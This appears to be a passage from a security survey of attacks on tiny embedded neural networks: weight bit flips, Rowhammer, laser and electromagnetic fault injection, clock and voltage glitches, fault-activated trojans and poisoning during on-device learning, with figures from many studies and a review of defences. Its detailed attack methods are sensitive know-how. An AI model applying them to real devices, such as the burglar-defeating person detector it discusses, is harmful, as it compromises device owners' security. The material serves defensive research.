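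Larger training steps also weakened the attack, because the weights moved too far from the values the adversary had planned for. Vuillod and colleagues recommend the largest step size that suits the task. Larger steps need no extra memory, but ordinary learning became unstable at the largest sizes they tried.

A device that learns alone can limit its updates by adding a term to the training loss that penalises departures from what the model learned before. In Pawlak and colleagues' tests, a stronger penalty reduced the harm to later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4 per cent but increased the harm to earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1 per cent.

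### Returning to a trusted model

Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the network's weights before training on each new task, then testing after training whether its activations have changed more than they do with clean data. If they have, the device restores the saved weights and skips the task.

The test detected 80 per cent of the attacks that corrupted a whole task and 60 per cent of those that corrupted half its classes. Its overall accuracy was 92.3 per cent for the first kind of attack and 86.2 per cent for the second. Only 8 per cent of the tasks were poisoned, so a test that never raised an alarm would have been 92 per cent accurate. The figures imply a false alarm on about one clean task in 15 for the first kind and one in nine for the second. After each false alarm, the device discards something it had learned correctly.

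The memory needed depends on how much of the network is trained. A last layer with 64 inputs and ten classes has 650 weights and biases, so a 32-bit copy takes 2.6 KB. The thumb-sized device described earlier trains all its weights, so it would need a second copy of every one. The device must also keep the new batch until the test finishes, because the test runs the batch through both the old and the new model.

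In a federation, the server has room to store many old versions of the model. But if the adversary has been making small changes over dozens of rounds, the last clean version may be many rounds old, and restoring it also discards everything the honest devices have contributed since.

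## Bit flips in stored weights

A bit flip changes a stored weight directly, so unlike poisoned data, it also works on a model that is no longer being trained. Much of the research is on how few flips an adversary needs, because attacks that disturb a memory chip can seldom change many bits precisely. An adversary who can write to the flash through a debug port, however, can replace every weight.

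### Why some bits matter more than others

An 8-bit weight consists of eight binary digits. In two's complement, the usual format for signed integers, the digits are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and −128, and the integer is the sum of the values whose digit is 1. The integer 5 is 00000101, or 4 + 1. If the scale is 0.01, it stands for a weight of 0.05. Flipping a single digit gives one of these results:

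| Value of the flipped digit | New digits | New integer | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00000100 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 00000111 | 7 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 00000001 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 00001101 | 13 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 00010101 | 21 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 00100101 | 37 | 0.37 |
| 64 | 01000101 | 69 | 0.69 |
| −128 (sign bit) | 10000101 | −123 | −1.23 |

Flipping a weight's lowest bit changes it no more than coarse rounding would, but flipping its sign bit moves it by 128 steps, half the available range. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one flip turns 85 into −43.

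This weight stays between −1.28 and 1.27 no matter which of its bits flip. A 32-bit floating-point weight can change far more because it is stored as a sign, a fraction and an exponent, which sets the power of two that multiplies the fraction. For example, 0.05 is stored as 1.6 × 2⁻⁵. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes the weight by less than a hundred-millionth, but flipping the highest bit of the exponent multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, to about 1.7 × 10³⁷. A weight that large dominates the sums it enters.

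### The Bit-Flip Attack

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) simulated one such exponent flip in a randomly chosen weight and found that it was enough to ruin ResNet-18. They considered this too easy to be interesting, since many deployed networks use integers, and set out to attack an 8-bit version.

Their attack looks for a small set of bits that, when flipped, raises the network's loss as far as possible. Training lowers the same loss, so the attack is roughly training in reverse, with a limit on how many bits may change. In this white-box attack, the adversary needs every weight, the network's structure and a small sample of inputs, but not the training data or the correct labels.

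On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million cut the network's accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent, the same as random guessing. Flipping 100 bits at random reduced accuracy by only 0.6 per cent.

The paper also reports results for ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights and is much closer in size to a TinyML model. Over five trials, 7 to 17 flips reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten classes from 92 per cent to below 11 per cent. A version with 4-bit weights took 7 to 12 flips, so coarser weights gave no extra protection. All of these flips were made in software, so the results show what flipped bits would do to a network but not whether anyone could produce them in a real chip.

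### Targeted errors and trojans

A classifier that starts guessing at random is easy to notice, so researchers designed later attacks to do less damage. In *T-BFA* (2020), flipping 27 of 88 million bits made a ResNet-18 label every hen as a goose. Its accuracy on the other classes was 59.35 per cent, about ten points below what Rakin and colleagues had measured for an unattacked ResNet-18, so an owner who tested the model might still have noticed the attack.

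*Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) describes TA-LBF, an attack that makes the network misclassify one particular input, such as one person's face, and needs no trigger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Aegis* that TA-LBF needs fewer than eight bit flips on average on an 8-bit ResNet-18.

Bit flips can also plant a trojan in a clean model after deployment. In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) designed a trigger that strongly activates certain neurons, and changed the last layer so that those neurons count towards the adversary's class. After 84 bit flips in a ResNet-18, the model assigned 92 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images with the trigger to that class. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell from 91.9 to 91.7 per cent for the most favourable target class, and further for the others.

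Flipping 84 exact bits is difficult in practice, but two later attacks need to flip only one. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents OneFlip, which works on full-precision models. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents SOLEFLIP, which works on quantised models and is therefore more relevant to TinyML.

| Attack | What the adversary wants | Flips | Result |
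|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-Flip Attack | General failure | 13 | Accuracy falls from 69.8% to 0.1% |
| T-BFA | One class mistaken for another | 27 | 100% success; 59.35% accuracy on other classes |
| TA-LBF | One input misclassified | Under 8 on average | Chosen input gets the chosen class |
| TBT | Trojan | 84 | 92% success |
| OneFlip | Trojan, full-precision model | 1 | 99.6% success on average; 0.06% accuracy loss |
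| SOLEFLIP | Trojan, quantised model | 1 | 98.9% success on average; 0.0% accuracy loss |

OneFlip still assumes white-box access to the weights, and its test networks all have millions of them. It is unclear whether a network with 20,000 weights would contain a bit the attack could use. If it did, the trojan detectors described earlier would be little help before deployment, because the model would still be clean.

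### The biases are not 8-bit numbers

Quantisation limits how much a bit flip can change a weight, but the network's biases are still 32-bit integers. In the two-word detector from the opening example, each unit of a bias stood for 0.0001, and the layer's outputs ran from 0 to 5.1. Flipping the second-highest bit of a bias would change the sum by 2³⁰ × 0.0001, or about 107,000. The chip would then clamp the result to 0 or 5.1, so the part of the layer that uses that bias would give the same output for every input.

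In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) compared random bit flips in the 32-bit numbers and the 8-bit weights of an 8-bit ResNet-18. A single flip among the 32-bit numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points. The median drop for a flip among the 8-bit weights was zero.

The CoarseHammer attack removes much of the need for white-box access. It requires the network's structure but not its weights or any data, because flipping almost any few bits in the biases is enough to degrade the network. In simulation, flipping up to 32 random bias bits reduced each of six image and speech networks to chance accuracy in at least 89.8 per cent of runs. The attacker can't choose which wrong answer the network gives.

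Three of the six networks are small enough for a microcontroller. Abumandour and colleagues attacked them on a server, with these median results in per cent:

| Network | Task | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after attack | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN | Spoken words | 22,600 | 92.0 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| ResNet8 | Small pictures | 77,700 | 78.0 | 11.1 | 11.2 |
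| MobileNetV1 | Person detection | 211,000 | 85.4 | 50.2 | 50.0 |

Small networks may also be less tolerant of random flips than the 2019 results suggest. Biases take up 9.7 per cent of the parameter bits in DS-CNN, a larger share than in the other five networks. When the researchers flipped bits at random across all parameters, DS-CNN's accuracy fell to chance in 33.4 per cent of runs, while the larger networks barely changed.

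Further training did not reliably repair the damage. When the three small networks were trained further during the attack, every run still ended with accuracy no better than chance.

### Why Rowhammer does not carry over to microcontrollers

Abumandour and colleagues produced their flips with Rowhammer, as do most bit-flip attacks on real computers. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks, so the computer refreshes it many times a second. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory so often between refreshes that nearby rows leak faster and some of their bits flip.

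The attack requires no physical access to the machine, but the adversary must run a program on it. That program must also make the operating system place the victim's weights in memory cells that are weak enough to flip. *DeepHammer* (2020), an early attack of this kind, had to search for bits that would damage the network if flipped and could be placed in such cells.

A typical microcontroller lacks the conditions that Rowhammer attacks depend on. Its flash traps charge behind an insulator for years, and its SRAM uses a small circuit to actively hold each bit, so neither relies on a charge that fades within a fraction of a second, as DRAM does. It often has no operating system for an attacker to manipulate, and it usually runs no second program that could do the hammering.

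Flipping specific bits is hard even in DRAM. Abumandour and colleagues calculated the odds for a memory that is very resistant to bit flips, after the adversary has searched 1 GiB of it for weak cells. The chance of being able to flip one particular bit was about 0.26 per cent, and for 28 particular bits it was practically zero. The chance of being able to flip at least one bit of some bias was about 95 per cent or more.

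The damage from a flipped bit depends on the network's weights, so research on that damage applies to any chip that stores them in the same format. The success rates of Rowhammer attacks don't apply to microcontrollers, where an adversary needs another way to flip bits, usually a physical one.

### Laser faults while the chip reads flash

A laser is the most precise physical method. In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) fired one at the flash of a microcontroller with a Cortex-M3, a common small processor, while it was reading a 32-bit word. They could make the chip read any single bit they chose as 1 when the flash held 0, and with two laser spots they could do this to two bits at once. The fault was repeatable and did not alter the stored data.

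The laser could turn a 0 into a 1 but not a 1 into a 0, so it could change small positive weights much more than small negative ones. A weight of 5, stored as 00000101, has a 0 in its sign bit, so the laser could turn it into −123. A weight of −5, stored as 11111011, has only one 0, and setting it to 1 gives −1, a change of 0.04 at a scale of 0.01.

The chip in this experiment ran a short test program that read known values, not a neural network. Hommes and colleagues report that work published in 2023 used the same kind of fault on a Cortex-M3 while it loaded a network's weights, and caused misclassifications. The attackers could do more harm with fewer faults when they took into account which bits mattered most.

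The fault is transient because the flash doesn't change. Convolution uses each weight at many positions in the input, so a program that fetches the weight again each time will mostly get the right value. The attacker also has to open the chip's package and needs a specialised laser bench.

In SRAM, by contrast, a laser can flip cells in either direction, and the wrong value stays until something overwrites it. This matters for devices that train their own weights and keep them in SRAM.

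### Electromagnetic pulses

An electromagnetic pulse can get through a chip's package but is much less precise than a laser. Goswami and colleagues (2025) aimed pulses at hardware that stores 8-bit weights in ferroelectric memory (FRAM), which, like flash, keeps its contents without power. Accuracy fell by up to 40 per cent. *Investigation of Security Vulnerabilities in Emerging Compute Architectures*, a doctoral thesis that covers this work, says the pulses corrupted the weights while the model was loading. According to Breier and colleagues, small networks were affected most, and they suggest that larger ones have more redundant weights.

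The result shows that an imprecise method can do serious damage. However, Hommes and colleagues list the hardware as a Zedboard, a development board built around a reprogrammable chip, so the result isn't direct evidence about a microcontroller that reads its weights from internal flash.

*The Weight of a Bit*, by Breier and colleagues, compares four number formats under the same kind of pulse. The researchers put up to 4 MB of a network's weights into a separate SRAM chip, applied one pulse, read the damaged weights back, and ran the network on a PC's graphics card. This setup isolates the effect of the number format well, but it did not include a microcontroller.

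Each pulse changed 6 to 7.5 per cent of the bits, whatever the format. At 7.5 per cent, that is about 2.5 million wrong bits in 4 MB, compared with the 13 that Rakin and colleagues chose. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, depending on which part of the network was in the chip:

| Network | Format | Clean | Front damaged | Middle damaged | Back damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8-bit integer | 68.8 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 6.4 |
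| ResNet-50 | 8-bit integer | 75.2 | 0.15 | 5.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 4-bit integer | 74.7 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 22.2 |
| VGG-11 | 32-bit floating point | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| VGG-11 | 16-bit floating point | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 62.8 |
| VGG-11 | 8-bit integer | 68.2 | 0.15 | 68.1 | 54.1 |
| VGG-11 | 4-bit integer | 68.2 | 0.07 | 65.0 | 20.2 |

Floating-point networks nearly always collapsed. Some of their weights grew to around 10³⁸, and in the 32-bit format about 1.3 per cent became "not a number", an error value that makes the result of any sum containing it "not a number" too. Integer weights cannot grow that large or become "not a number". The 8-bit networks held up better than the 4-bit ones when the damage was at the back of the network, perhaps partly because one wrong byte can corrupt two 4-bit weights.

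According to the paper's abstract, the 8-bit VGG-11 "retains Top-1 accuracy of around 70%". Its clean accuracy was 68.2 per cent, so this figure can only refer to damage to the middle of the network, which had almost no effect. Damage to the front reduced accuracy to 0.15 per cent, barely better than guessing.

The middle of VGG-11 survived because it is so large. One layer takes up about 98 MB at 8 bits per weight, and Breier and colleagues estimate that a pulse changed only 0.6 per cent of its weights. No TinyML model has a layer this large. The person detector takes up 300 KB, less than a tenth of the 4 MB chip, so a similar pulse could damage its first and last layers together.

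The kind of fault may also have limited the damage to the integer networks. Many of the damaged bytes ended up as 11111111 or 11111110. In the two's-complement format that Breier and colleagues describe, these bytes represent −1 and −2, which are close to zero, although the paper says that such a byte sets an integer weight to its maximum. A chip whose faults produce other values might do more harm to an 8-bit network.

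### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to each word in memory. The memory hardware recalculates these bits when it reads the word, and if one bit is wrong, the mismatch shows which. A common code adds 7 check bits to every 32 bits of data, which takes 22 per cent more memory, and can correct one wrong bit or detect two. The checking circuit has to be built into the chip, and only some microcontrollers have one for their flash.

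Such a code could correct Dumont and colleagues' single-bit fault if the circuit checks the data after the point where the laser disturbs it. It would detect their two-bit fault but couldn't correct it. The pulses in Breier and colleagues' tests would cause too many errors for the code to handle, since an error rate of 7.5 per cent means about three wrong bits in an average 39-bit word. Rowhammer has also flipped bits in DRAM with ECC.

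### Checksums over the weights

A checksum over the weights needs no special hardware. The maker calculates it for each group of weights before deployment, and the device recalculates it while the model is in use. RADAR, one such method, uses a 2-bit checksum per group. Breier and colleagues report that RADAR detected 96.1 per cent of attacks on ResNet-18, while adding about 1 per cent to the computation and using 5.6 KB of memory. Scaled to its size, the person detector would need about 150 bytes.

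RADAR has low overhead partly because it protects the highest bits of the 8-bit weights, which earlier attacks nearly always targeted. Abumandour and colleagues point out that this leaves the biases exposed. HASHTAG uses stronger hashes. It checks the layers that a search like the Bit-Flip Attack would pick, but CoarseHammer doesn't follow that search.

Wang and colleagues object that runtime checks need a separate, trusted process to monitor the model constantly, and that many devices lack one. On a microcontroller where all software shares one memory, the checking code is as exposed as the model. An attacker can also recalculate a simple checksum, as they can for an update, though this would be much harder for someone who can only cause faults.

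Checksums can also miss transient faults. If a laser changes a weight only as the network reads it, a checksum program that reads the flash a moment later gets the correct value.

### Changing the weights to limit the damage

Weight reconstruction tries to reduce the effect of a flip without detecting it. Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues (2026), in *MAED*, describe how it works:

1. Just before inference, the device divides the weights into small groups and averages each group.
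2. It rounds each average to the nearest of a few preset levels, which can cancel a small change.
3. It clips every weight in the group to a narrow range around that level.

Suppose a group has eight weights of 5 and a bit flip turns one into −123. That weight changes by 128 steps, but the group's average changes by only 16, from 5 to −11. Clipping then pulls the corrupted weight most of the way back, so some error remains, and it may also pull the other seven towards the wrong average.

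The device must do this extra work before each inference, and clipping can alter unusual weights even without an attack. The method also does not cover the biases, because its designers assumed they were too small a target for Rowhammer.

A more drastic option is binarisation, which allows only weights of −1 and +1. It raised the average number of flips that the Bit-Flip Attack needed on a ResNet-20 from 28 to 541. However, the maker has to retrain the network from scratch, and in Wang and colleagues' tests the main version lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 11.2 points. Binarisation also made targeted attacks easier, reducing the flips needed for a TBT trojan from 206 to 50 in one comparison.

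Clipping the activations is simpler. The maker records the largest value that each layer normally produces, and the device cuts off anything above it. Clipping makes sense for floating-point networks, where a fault can produce enormous values. An 8-bit network already cuts its activations off at almost the same limits, so CoarseHammer's success rate did not change on any of the six networks when Abumandour and colleagues added Ranger, a clipping method.

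### Aegis

Wang and colleagues' defence, Aegis, adds small extra classifiers to a network's hidden layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each input, the device randomly selects which classifiers can be used, so the attacker can't know which part of the network will produce the output. Training also exposes the extra classifiers to simulated bit flips, which makes them more tolerant of faults.

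The table shows the attack success rates, in per cent, for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 when the adversary could flip 50 bits. ProFlip is another trojan attack, which can flip bits in any layer:

| Attack | No defence | Aegis | Aegis, with an attack adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 70.7 | 19.9 | 31.1 |
| TA-LBF | 100.0 | 6.3 | 60.8 |
| ProFlip | 96.9 | 19.8 | 38.4 |

Aegis makes these attacks harder but doesn't stop them, and Wang and colleagues didn't intend it to. It works less well against CoarseHammer, which it wasn't designed for. Using CoarseHammer, Abumandour and colleagues reduced a protected ResNet-18's accuracy to chance in every run, with a median of six flips compared with four on the unprotected network. Most of the biases they changed were in early layers that feed nearly all of the exits, so the exits failed together.

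Wang and colleagues found that Aegis reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points and cut the average inference time to between 46 and 59 per cent of the original, because most inputs left the network early. But it more than tripled the size of ResNet-32, from 1.9 to 6.1 MB. They consider the increase acceptable because many embedded devices have gigabytes of memory, and they tested Aegis on two devices with 4 GB.

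No microcontroller board described earlier has more than 2 MB of flash. ResNet-32 has about 460,000 weights, so the reported sizes suggest 32-bit storage. At 8 bits per weight, the model would grow from about 0.5 to 1.5 MB. That would fit on the largest of those boards but leave little room for other software or a spare update slot.

### Checks built into the chip

The software defences above mostly assume that the damage is in memory. Maji, Lee and colleagues built an accelerator chip that also handles faults that occur while it is reading the model, using a lightweight cipher to check the data as it arrives. According to *An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks*, a later article on the design, the same checks also detect faults elsewhere in the computation. A device maker would have to choose such a chip at the design stage.

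## Faults injected while the model is computing

An adversary can change a network's answer without changing its stored weights. During an inference, the chip briefly holds activations, sums and scores, and an error in one of them can turn "person" into "no person". The next inference uses the same intact weights and normally gives the right answer. Comparing the flash with the maker's file afterwards would therefore show no difference, even if the wrong answer had already caused a lock to open.

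### What a disturbance does to a chip

At each tick of a processor's clock, its registers capture new values. Between ticks, electrical signals pass through logic gates and settle on the next values. Designers leave enough time between ticks for the slowest signal to arrive, and most fault methods disrupt this timing.

A voltage glitch is a very short disturbance of the power supply. Gates switch more slowly at low voltage, so some signals arrive late and a register captures the wrong value, as Etim and Szefer (2025) explain in *Fault Attacks on ML-based Quantum Control and Error Correction*. A clock glitch inserts an extra tick too early, so the processor moves on before finishing the current step. Both kinds of glitch affect the whole chip at once.

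Electromagnetic pulses and lasers act on a small part of the chip. Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, used both on a microcontroller with a Cortex-M4, a common 32-bit processor. The pulse comes from a small coil near the chip and changes voltages in the circuit, which alters how long signals take. Laser light frees electric charge in the silicon, and the resulting current can change individual bits. The area where the pulse had a useful effect measured 0.2 by 0.1 mm on a 4 by 4 mm chip.

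Instructions, like weights, are numbers that the processor reads from memory. If a disturbance corrupts an instruction during the read, the processor may carry out a different one, or one that does nothing (an instruction skip). Other disturbances corrupt data, and many have no effect or crash the chip.

Huckelberry and colleagues consider the instruction skip perhaps the most interesting fault for TinyML, because it can also give an attacker extra privileges or reveal secret keys. Neural networks are especially exposed because their code consists largely of loops. Skipping the instruction that starts the next iteration of a loop can remove thousands of multiplications, whereas skipping a single multiplication out of 336,000 will rarely matter.

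### How the effect depends on the stage

Hommes and colleagues used a pulse to disturb a Cortex-M4 while it copied the input into working memory. The pulse changed a pixel's value to zero. If it had made the chip skip the instruction that fetches the pixel, the previous pixel's value would have stayed in the register, so the pulse must have corrupted the data without causing a skip. An ordinary model's answers did not change, which is unsurprising when only one pixel in 784 is wrong.

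**Convolution.** Gaine and colleagues' network sorted small pictures of clothing into ten classes. It had 70,914 parameters and got 77 of 100 test pictures right on the chip. Its first layer applied 32 filters (small grids of weights) in a loop, and skipping a single instruction could end the loop early. In simulations, accuracy stayed between 75 and 82 per cent even with nearly half of the filters left out. Ending the loop at the first filter reduced accuracy to 10 per cent, the same as guessing. Experiments with electromagnetic pulses gave almost the same results.

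When the loop ended that early, the chip repeated its previous answer, because the activations from the previous picture were still in SRAM. A stranger could exploit this by standing in front of a face-recognition lock just after the owner. Gaine and colleagues recommend clearing the memory between inferences. That would stop the lock from reusing the owner's result, although the layer would still produce a wrong output.

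The effect also depends on how the programmer wrote the loop. Gaine and colleagues simulated a similar skip in Arm's optimised routines, and the network labelled 98 of 100 pictures "T-shirt".

A fault injected while the network adds a neuron's bias can replace the bias with a very large number, which then dominates the neuron's sum. Gaine and colleagues disturbed one bias at a time in a layer of 24 neurons. For the first four neurons, accuracy fell to between 26 and 41 per cent with a laser, and to between 35 and 56 per cent with an electromagnetic pulse. Corrupting the first neuron's bias made the network classify about half of the pictures as "T-shirt".

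**Activation functions.** The first practical study of physical faults in a neural network concerned this stage. Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepLaser*, fired a laser at an ATmega328P, the basic 8-bit chip mentioned at the start, while it ran a tiny network with 12 hidden neurons. They tested three activation functions in the hidden layer, with one fault each time:

| Function | What it normally does | Output after the fault |
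|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Replaces negative values with 0 | Always 0 |
| Sigmoid | Turns any number into a value y between 0 and 1 | 1 − y |
| Tanh | Turns any number into a value y between −1 and 1 | −y |

The sigmoid result comes from a missing minus sign. The function computes y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and without the minus sign it gives 1 − y, so an output of 0.9 becomes 0.1.

Breier and colleagues then simulated these faults in larger networks that read handwritten digits. To make a network wrong more than half of the time, an attacker had to fault at least half of the neurons in the last hidden layer with sigmoid or tanh activations, and three quarters with ReLU. On a real chip, they faulted only single neurons in a very small network.

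Gaine and colleagues produced the opposite ReLU fault, in which negative values pass through unchanged. With the laser, this fault lowered accuracy only from 77 to 74 per cent. The electromagnetic pulse lowered accuracy to 61 per cent, apparently because the pulse sometimes also forced positive values to zero, which the simulation had not predicted.

Skipping an instruction during softmax can make the first class win with apparent certainty, whatever the input was. Softmax turns the network's last numbers into scores by raising e to the power of each number and dividing each result by the total. If the numbers for three classes are 2, 5 and 1, the powers are 7.4, 148.4 and 2.7, so the scores are 0.05, 0.94 and 0.02, and the second class wins. If a skip ends the loop that computes the powers after the first class, the other two powers stay at zero. The total is then 7.4, and the scores are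 1, 0 and 0.

Breier and colleagues had found no usable fault in softmax. Fukuda, Yoshida and Fujino (2022) managed it with a clock glitch on another 8-bit microcontroller. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures*, did the same on a Cortex-M4, using a digit classifier with about 53,000 parameters. Its accuracy on 10,000 images fell from 95.88 to 16.09 per cent, and most of the wrong answers were "0", the first class. (The paper also gives a count of 1,069 correct answers, or 10.7 per cent, which doesn't match.)

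Lee and colleagues also tested a network that only distinguishes 0 from 1. Such networks often use a single sigmoid output, and a fault that removes the sigmoid's minus sign reverses the answer. One fault per image cut accuracy from 100 to 1.2 per cent. In a hidden layer, the outputs of other neurons would usually mask the same error.

### Voltage glitches and the most fragile layers

Etim and Szefer ran two networks on a Cortex-M4 and disturbed each with a single voltage glitch. Both networks correct errors in quantum computers, but the chip and the method are the same as for any other small model. One is a fully connected network with 32 classes, in which a glitch in an early layer caused wrong answers more often than a glitch in a later one. The other is a convolutional network that chooses a corrective action. A glitch in its first or last layer reduced its accuracy from 100 per cent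 to as low as 21.57 per cent.

Lee and colleagues, by contrast, consider the output layer the best target, and *DeepLaser* makes a similar argument for layers close to the output. Both views can be right. Early layers are often large and take longer to run, which gives an attacker more chances to cause a fault that matters, while an accurate fault in the output layer has a more predictable effect because that layer contains only a few numbers.

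In the newest study, *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) attacked small programs that learn by trial and error which action earns the most reward. One program used a neural network with 340 parameters to cross a simple grid. With the network's weights fixed, voltage glitches produced a wrong move in 10,569 of 475,870 trials, or 2.2 per cent. This rate doesn't measure how robust the network is, because the trials were part of a search for effective glitch settings, and a finished attack would use only the best ones. They also tested only a small fraction of the possible moments during an inference.

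The main microcontroller results, each with one disturbance per inference, were:

| Study | Chip | Method | Model | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breier and colleagues | 8-bit ATmega328P | Laser | 12 hidden neurons | Not measured on the chip |
| Gaine and colleagues | Cortex-M4 | Laser, electromagnetic | 70,914 parameters | 77% to between 10% and 74%, depending on the stage |
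| Lee and colleagues | Cortex-M4 | Clock | About 53,000 parameters, ten classes | 95.88% to 16.09% |
| Lee and colleagues | Cortex-M4 | Clock | Two classes | 100% to 1.2% |
| Etim and Szefer | Cortex-M4 | Voltage | Convolutional network | 100% to 21.57% |

The table doesn't show which method is strongest, because the studies attacked different code and had different ways of choosing the best settings.

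### Passing faults that leave lasting damage

If a device trains its own network, a brief fault can cause lasting changes to the weights. Slooff and colleagues glitched their 340-parameter network during a training step and changed its weights in 29 to 35 per cent of the search trials. In the worst cases, every parameter became "not a number", which made the network useless.

They also tested a simulated traffic light controller that kept learning while it ran. It used no neural network and stored the value of each action in a table of 512 numbers. A single infinite value in that table raised the vehicles' total waiting time from about 133 to 19,500 seconds. The error spread to only about 20 of the 512 numbers, but these were the ones the controller used when traffic was jammed. The controller did not recover within the test's 100 training rounds.

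Protection against unreliable data may not protect such a controller from glitches. Slooff and colleagues tested a learning method designed for unpredictable environments, and glitches still put infinite values into its table. The method allows for uncertainty about the result of an action, but it relies on the processor to do arithmetic correctly.

Faults can also do lasting damage to a model that isn't learning, if its weights are in working memory. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, applied electromagnetic pulses to a USB accelerator that receives its model from another computer. At the most sensitive spots, 18 to 31 per cent of single pulses reduced accuracy to below 5 per cent until someone reloaded the model. This happened even when the device was idle. The accelerator is much larger than a microcontroller, but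 a microcontroller that keeps its weights in SRAM might suffer the same kind of damage.

### Arbitrary errors and chosen ones

Most of these attacks cause wrong outputs but don't let the attacker choose them. Some give partial control. The softmax fault favours whichever class the designer put first, and Etim and Szefer's second network often output one particular action regardless of its input. An attacker who wants a different result needs another fault.

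Researchers use "targeted" to mean different degrees of control. Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) describe their clock-glitch attack as the first successful targeted misclassification of a convolutional network on an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits. The attack disturbs argmax, the step that picks the class with the highest score. Hommes and colleagues point out that the attacker chooses which correct class the circuit skips, but not the class that replaces it. They also decline to count an earlier FPGA attack as targeted, although Lee and colleagues report that it put up to 93 per cent of inputs into classes the attacker had specified.

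The distinction disappears when there are only two classes. Whenever a person detector misclassifies a person, it outputs "no person", which is what a burglar wants. A simple device may therefore be easier to exploit than a complicated one.

However, a fault can't always switch the answer, even when only two are possible. Slooff and colleagues' traffic light chose between two actions by comparing two stored numbers. None of the 4,520 voltage glitches they applied in each of two traffic situations changed the choice, and 99 to 100 per cent crashed the chip. They suggest that a disturbance strong enough to affect a single comparison also stops the program. Lee and colleagues' two-class network failed almost every time, but it had a vulnerable minus sign, and they glitched the clock instead of the voltage.

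### A fault that activates a trojan

Hommes and colleagues gain full control of the model's answer with the two-stage attack described earlier, in which a fault activates a trojan already in the model. The trigger is one particular wrong value inside the network. This value doesn't occur in normal use and has no noticeable effect on a clean model.

They tested 8-bit networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) on two Cortex-M4 boards, one for each fault method. The table shows how often a single attempt produced the intended fault, in per cent:

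| Data | Where the fault occurred | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Input pixel | 34.3 | 32.2 |
| MNIST | First convolution | 20.2 | 99.9 |
| MNIST | Second convolution | 17.8 | 100.0 |
| MNIST | Second convolution, one chosen instruction | 13.0 | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | Second convolution | 5.8 | 100.0 |

Whenever the intended fault occurred, the network output the attacker's chosen class, so the attack's success depends only on whether the fault occurs. If each attempt has a 13 per cent chance of causing the fault, an attacker has about a 75 per cent chance of at least one success in ten tries, and Hommes and colleagues observed 76 per cent. At 5.8 per cent per attempt, the chance of success in ten tries falls to about 45 per cent, and an attacker would need about 50 tries to reach 95 per cent.

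Voltage glitches were far more reliable than electromagnetic ones inside the network, but the comparison is not quite fair. The electromagnetic tests used an ordinary, unmodified development board, while the voltage tests used a board made for this kind of experiment.

The four trojan detectors described earlier (Neural Cleanse, STRIP, activation clustering and ABS) did worse the deeper the trigger was:

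| Trigger | Detected on MNIST | Detected on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Input pixel | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| First convolution | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Second convolution | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Most of these methods look for the trigger in the input, but a fault deep in the network may have no equivalent there. Activation clustering had the only success against the deepest trigger, but it needs training data that a maker who bought the model usually wouldn't have.

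Hommes and colleagues also adapted STRIP so that it injects the fault during its own checks. The adapted version detected the trojan almost perfectly but rejected nearly every ordinary input. It also requires the defender to know which fault the attacker will use. The researchers think a better compromise is possible but did not build one.

### Running the computation more than once

Huckelberry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers can do little against fault injection except choose a robust microcontroller. Software defences have since looked more promising, but each depends on assumptions about what the attacker can disturb.

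The simplest defence is to run the network twice and compare the answers. With three runs, the device can also take a majority vote. Both methods work if a fault affects only one run. An attacker who repeats the softmax fault in every run would make the network output the first class each time, so the answers would match. The defence also depends on the input and the comparison being uncorrupted. For the two-word detector from the opening example, two runs would take about 98 milliseconds and three about 147.

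Slooff and colleagues tested a form of this on the traffic light. The device kept three copies of its table and corrected each updated value by majority vote. In 200 attempts to disturb an update, the vote corrected all 72 faults that got into the table. The other 128 attempts halted the device, so an attacker could still disable the traffic light.

The vote can't correct an error that reaches all three copies, such as a wrong reward that the program reads once and uses three times. The test did not include attacks on the voting step or attempts to corrupt several copies in the same update. In the grid task, voltage glitches could change the chosen action despite the vote. Each update also took more than twice as long, and a neural network protected the same way would need three copies of its weights.

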